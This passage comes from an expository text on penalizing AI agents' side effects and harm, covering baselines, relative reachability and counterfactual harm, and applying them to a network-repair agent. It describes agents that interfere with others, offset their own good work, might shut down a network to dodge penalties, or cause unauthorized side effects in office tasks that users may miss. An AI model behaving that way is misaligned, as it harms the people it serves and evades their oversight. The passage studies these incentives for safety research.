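The state $s'$ is the baseline, the course of events against which the penalty measures the agent's effect. The function $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. There are three common baselines, and each can create a bad incentive:

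| Baseline | What it represents | Possible bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Preventing changes that others make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the agent's own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Leaving delayed harm uncorrected |

For the deviation, Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, the average loss of access to all possible states $x$:

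$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\ 0\big)$$

Here $R(s; x)$ is close to 1 if the agent can get from $s$ to $x$ quickly and 0 if it never can. A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalties in small grid worlds, scoring the desired behavior as 1 and the undesired behavior as 0. In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline lowered the score to 0, because the agent took the sushi off the belt before the customer could eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, and the penalty applied no matter who did it. They call the agent's behavior interference.

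In another world, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. With the inaction baseline, the agent collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt, a behavior called offsetting, for a score of 0. The vase breaks if the agent never acts, so every further step with an intact vase counted as a deviation. Versions that penalized only irreversible losses of access avoided offsetting, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in both worlds and in a third, where the agent had to move a box without trapping it in a corner.

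The network agent could go wrong in the same ways. If the starting state were the baseline, the agent would have a reason to stop customers from canceling their contracts. If inaction were the baseline and the agent had saved the network from a storm that would have destroyed it, every day of working service would add to the agent's penalty. An agent that had received its whole reward at once might then shut the network down to avoid further penalties.

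### When undoing an action is the right thing to do

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset, but sometimes an agent should offset. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The stepwise method predicts this and penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

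The 2020 paper therefore goes back to comparing the agent with one that has done nothing since the start. It also replaces the penalty with a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In a deterministic environment, a task that would take the agent $n$ steps and the inactive agent $n'$ steps contributes $\gamma^{\max(n, n')}$ to this reward. The agent thus gains nothing from preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway, such as access to the sushi.

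The paper also defines interference formally. Take away the reward for the current task, so that only the extra reward remains. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy then earns more than the baseline policy. The tests counted undesired behaviors per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
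| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from exact calculations, which ran out of memory in a larger world with three boxes. An agent using a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere, but their proof applies only to deterministic environments, so it doesn't cover random events such as storms and blackouts.

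Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent driving on a highway does nothing, the car will probably crash. The 2018 paper had already described how a driving agent could spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. An agent in charge of network repairs has the same problem, since a network that nobody repairs is a very low standard to compare its work against.

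Lindner and colleagues also point out that in a chaotic environment, any action can change the details of everything that follows, including the weather. A penalty strong enough to prevent harmful changes might then stop the agent from acting at all. Storms can still be exogenous in such a world if the agent's actions don't change their probability. Driving a repair van, for example, might change which days have storms without making storms more frequent. A penalty that compares exact states would count the different weather against the agent, but one that compares probabilities would not.

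Researchers have not settled on a baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction, because that baseline penalizes each effect only once and never penalizes inaction. Lindner and colleagues call for a new baseline that lets an agent close the door but not put the vase back on the belt.

Recent tests of language-model agents instead measure whether the user authorized the agent's changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) ran 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls success with such side effects "harmful success" and warns that users may miss the damage because the task appears to have gone well. Authorization is easier to define for files and calendars than for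 a physical network, where other people and the weather also change things.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also compares the world with the agent to the world without it, but in terms of value. An agent is detrimental if its expected performance is below the value people would get without the agent. The paper defines catastrophe using a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, such as one in which every state is drawn at random. The closer performance falls to that level, the more catastrophic it is. A robot that knocks over a vase barely lowers performance towards that level, while one that undid centuries of human progress would lower it most of the way. Blackouts lower the value whether or not the agent is deployed, so they don't make the agent look detrimental.

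### Harm compared with a default action

Doctors often distinguish between a death from disease and a death from treatment, and *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) builds that distinction into an objective. In its example, half of all untreated patients die. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% recovery rate, but only the second kills patients who would have lived without treatment. They are half of the 20% it kills, or 10% of all patients.

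The harm of an action $a$ with outcome $y$, relative to a default action $\bar a$, is the expected loss compared with what the default would have produced under the same circumstances $x$:

$$h(a, x, y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\ U(\bar a, x, Y_{\bar a}) - U(a, x, y)\} \,\big|\, a, x, y\big]$$

Here $U$ is the user's utility and $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have produced. Benefit is the same quantity with the subtraction reversed. The average benefit minus the average harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default. A harm-averse agent maximizes $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ is the extra weight given to harm.

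Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. Suppose Alice has an investment with an average return of \$100 and a standard deviation of \$100. An AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, add a guaranteed \$10, or cancel it and return \$80. If the assistant subtracts 0.005 times the variance from the average return, it scores the original investment at 50, the investment with the extra \$10 at 60, and cancellation at 80. It therefore cancels, even though adding \$10 would leave Alice better off than her original investment in every case. Richens and colleagues show that no level of variance aversion would make the assistant add the \$10, because penalizing variance treats market losses as if the assistant had caused them. A harm-averse assistant never lowers Alice's average return.

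In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, reducing the dose slightly from the most effective level removed 90% of the expected harm but only 2% of the benefit.

Richens and colleagues also prove that no fixed objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes can reliably replace the counterfactual one. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, the environment can change so that even a retrained agent may choose an action that causes more harm for no gain in expected utility. A penalty on outages alone, for instance, would stop working if repairs began to strain the power grid, as in the earlier example. The proof doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

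Like the counterfactual test for assigning credit, the counterfactual objective needs an assumption that data can't confirm. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume a correlation $\rho$ between each person's outcomes under two different actions. With normally distributed outcomes, the share of people whom action $a$ harms relative to $a'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a') - r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_{a'}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right),$$

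where $r$ is the average outcome, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\Phi$ the standard normal distribution function. If surgery is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2, surgery harms 36% of patients at $\rho = 0$ but only 13% at $\rho = 0.9$. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption but can't identify the right value.

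*Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a critique with almost the same title as the 2022 paper, adds that ranking three or more options by harm may not give a consistent order. Suppose three types of patient are equally common. The first does best on treatment A, then B, then C. The second does best on B, then C, then A, and the third on C, then A, then B. Two-thirds of patients do better on A than on B, two-thirds on B than on C, and two-thirds on C than on A, so whichever treatment a doctor chooses, another would have been better for most patients.

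### Whether the agent should answer for the storm

Choosing a default matters most when an agent fails to prevent something. The blackout causes no harm under any default, but the storm is harder to judge. At the original rent of 0.5 a day, the average daily benefit and harm are:

| Default | Agent's choice | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | Rent the link | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Link | Go without it | 0.50 | 0.90 |

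If the default is to go without the link, an agent that rents it harms the operator slightly on every quiet day by wasting the rent, while an agent that leaves the network exposed to a storm does no harm. An agent with $\lambda$ above about 0.8 would therefore go without the link, even though renting it saves 0.4 a day on average. If the default is to have the link, a harm-averse agent rents it at any $\lambda$.

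The case for holding the agent responsible is that it could have avoided a loss of 900 for a rent of 0.5, and the operator gave it that decision to make. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment harms the patient, while a bystander who does nothing only fails to help. Whether the agent acts or fails to act can also depend on trivial details. To give up the link, it has to cancel a rental that renews automatically but can simply do nothing if the rental expires every night, and the storm does the same damage either way.

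The argument against holding an agent responsible for losses it fails to prevent is that there may be no end to them. A network agent might be able to protect other companies from storms too, and if it had to answer for all such losses, it would have a reason to interfere in other people's affairs, as in the sushi example. Krakovna and colleagues accept in the 2020 paper that doing nothing can have bad outcomes, but they don't count those outcomes as the agent's side effects. *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents with penalties for breaking rules, recommends penalizing only what an agent does, not what it omits. It relies on the task-completion reward to keep the agent active. When the researchers removed that reward and kept the penalty, task success fell to zero in every training run.

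The objection about endless duties is much weaker for the operator's own storm damage than for other companies' losses, because the operator asked the agent to choose whether to rent the link. The agent can have a duty to prevent that damage without having a duty to prevent every loss.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. An action is harmful if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative could have led to a better one. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters expect tips, but not in countries where they don't. By the same reasoning, leaving the network without a link harms customers who were promised protection from storms, but may not harm customers who bought only a basic service.

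Beckers and colleagues argue that measuring harm against a default action can excuse too much. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug, making the guidelines the default would mean that the doctor did no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that, to judge whether the drug itself did harm, one should compare it with no treatment. They also object that, under the rival definition, people can be blamed for losses they could not have prevented. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. The rival definition can still count the officer's decision as harmful, because it allows one to imagine the rescue while assuming that the second sharpshooter still doesn't fire.

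The answer can also depend on which options the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash, injuring its driver, Bob. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, it spared Bob a more serious injury. But Bob says he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes that option, the car left him worse off than it needed to. Similarly, someone could defend a network agent that never considered the spare link by saying its only alternative was worse, and its operator could object that using the link would have avoided the harm.
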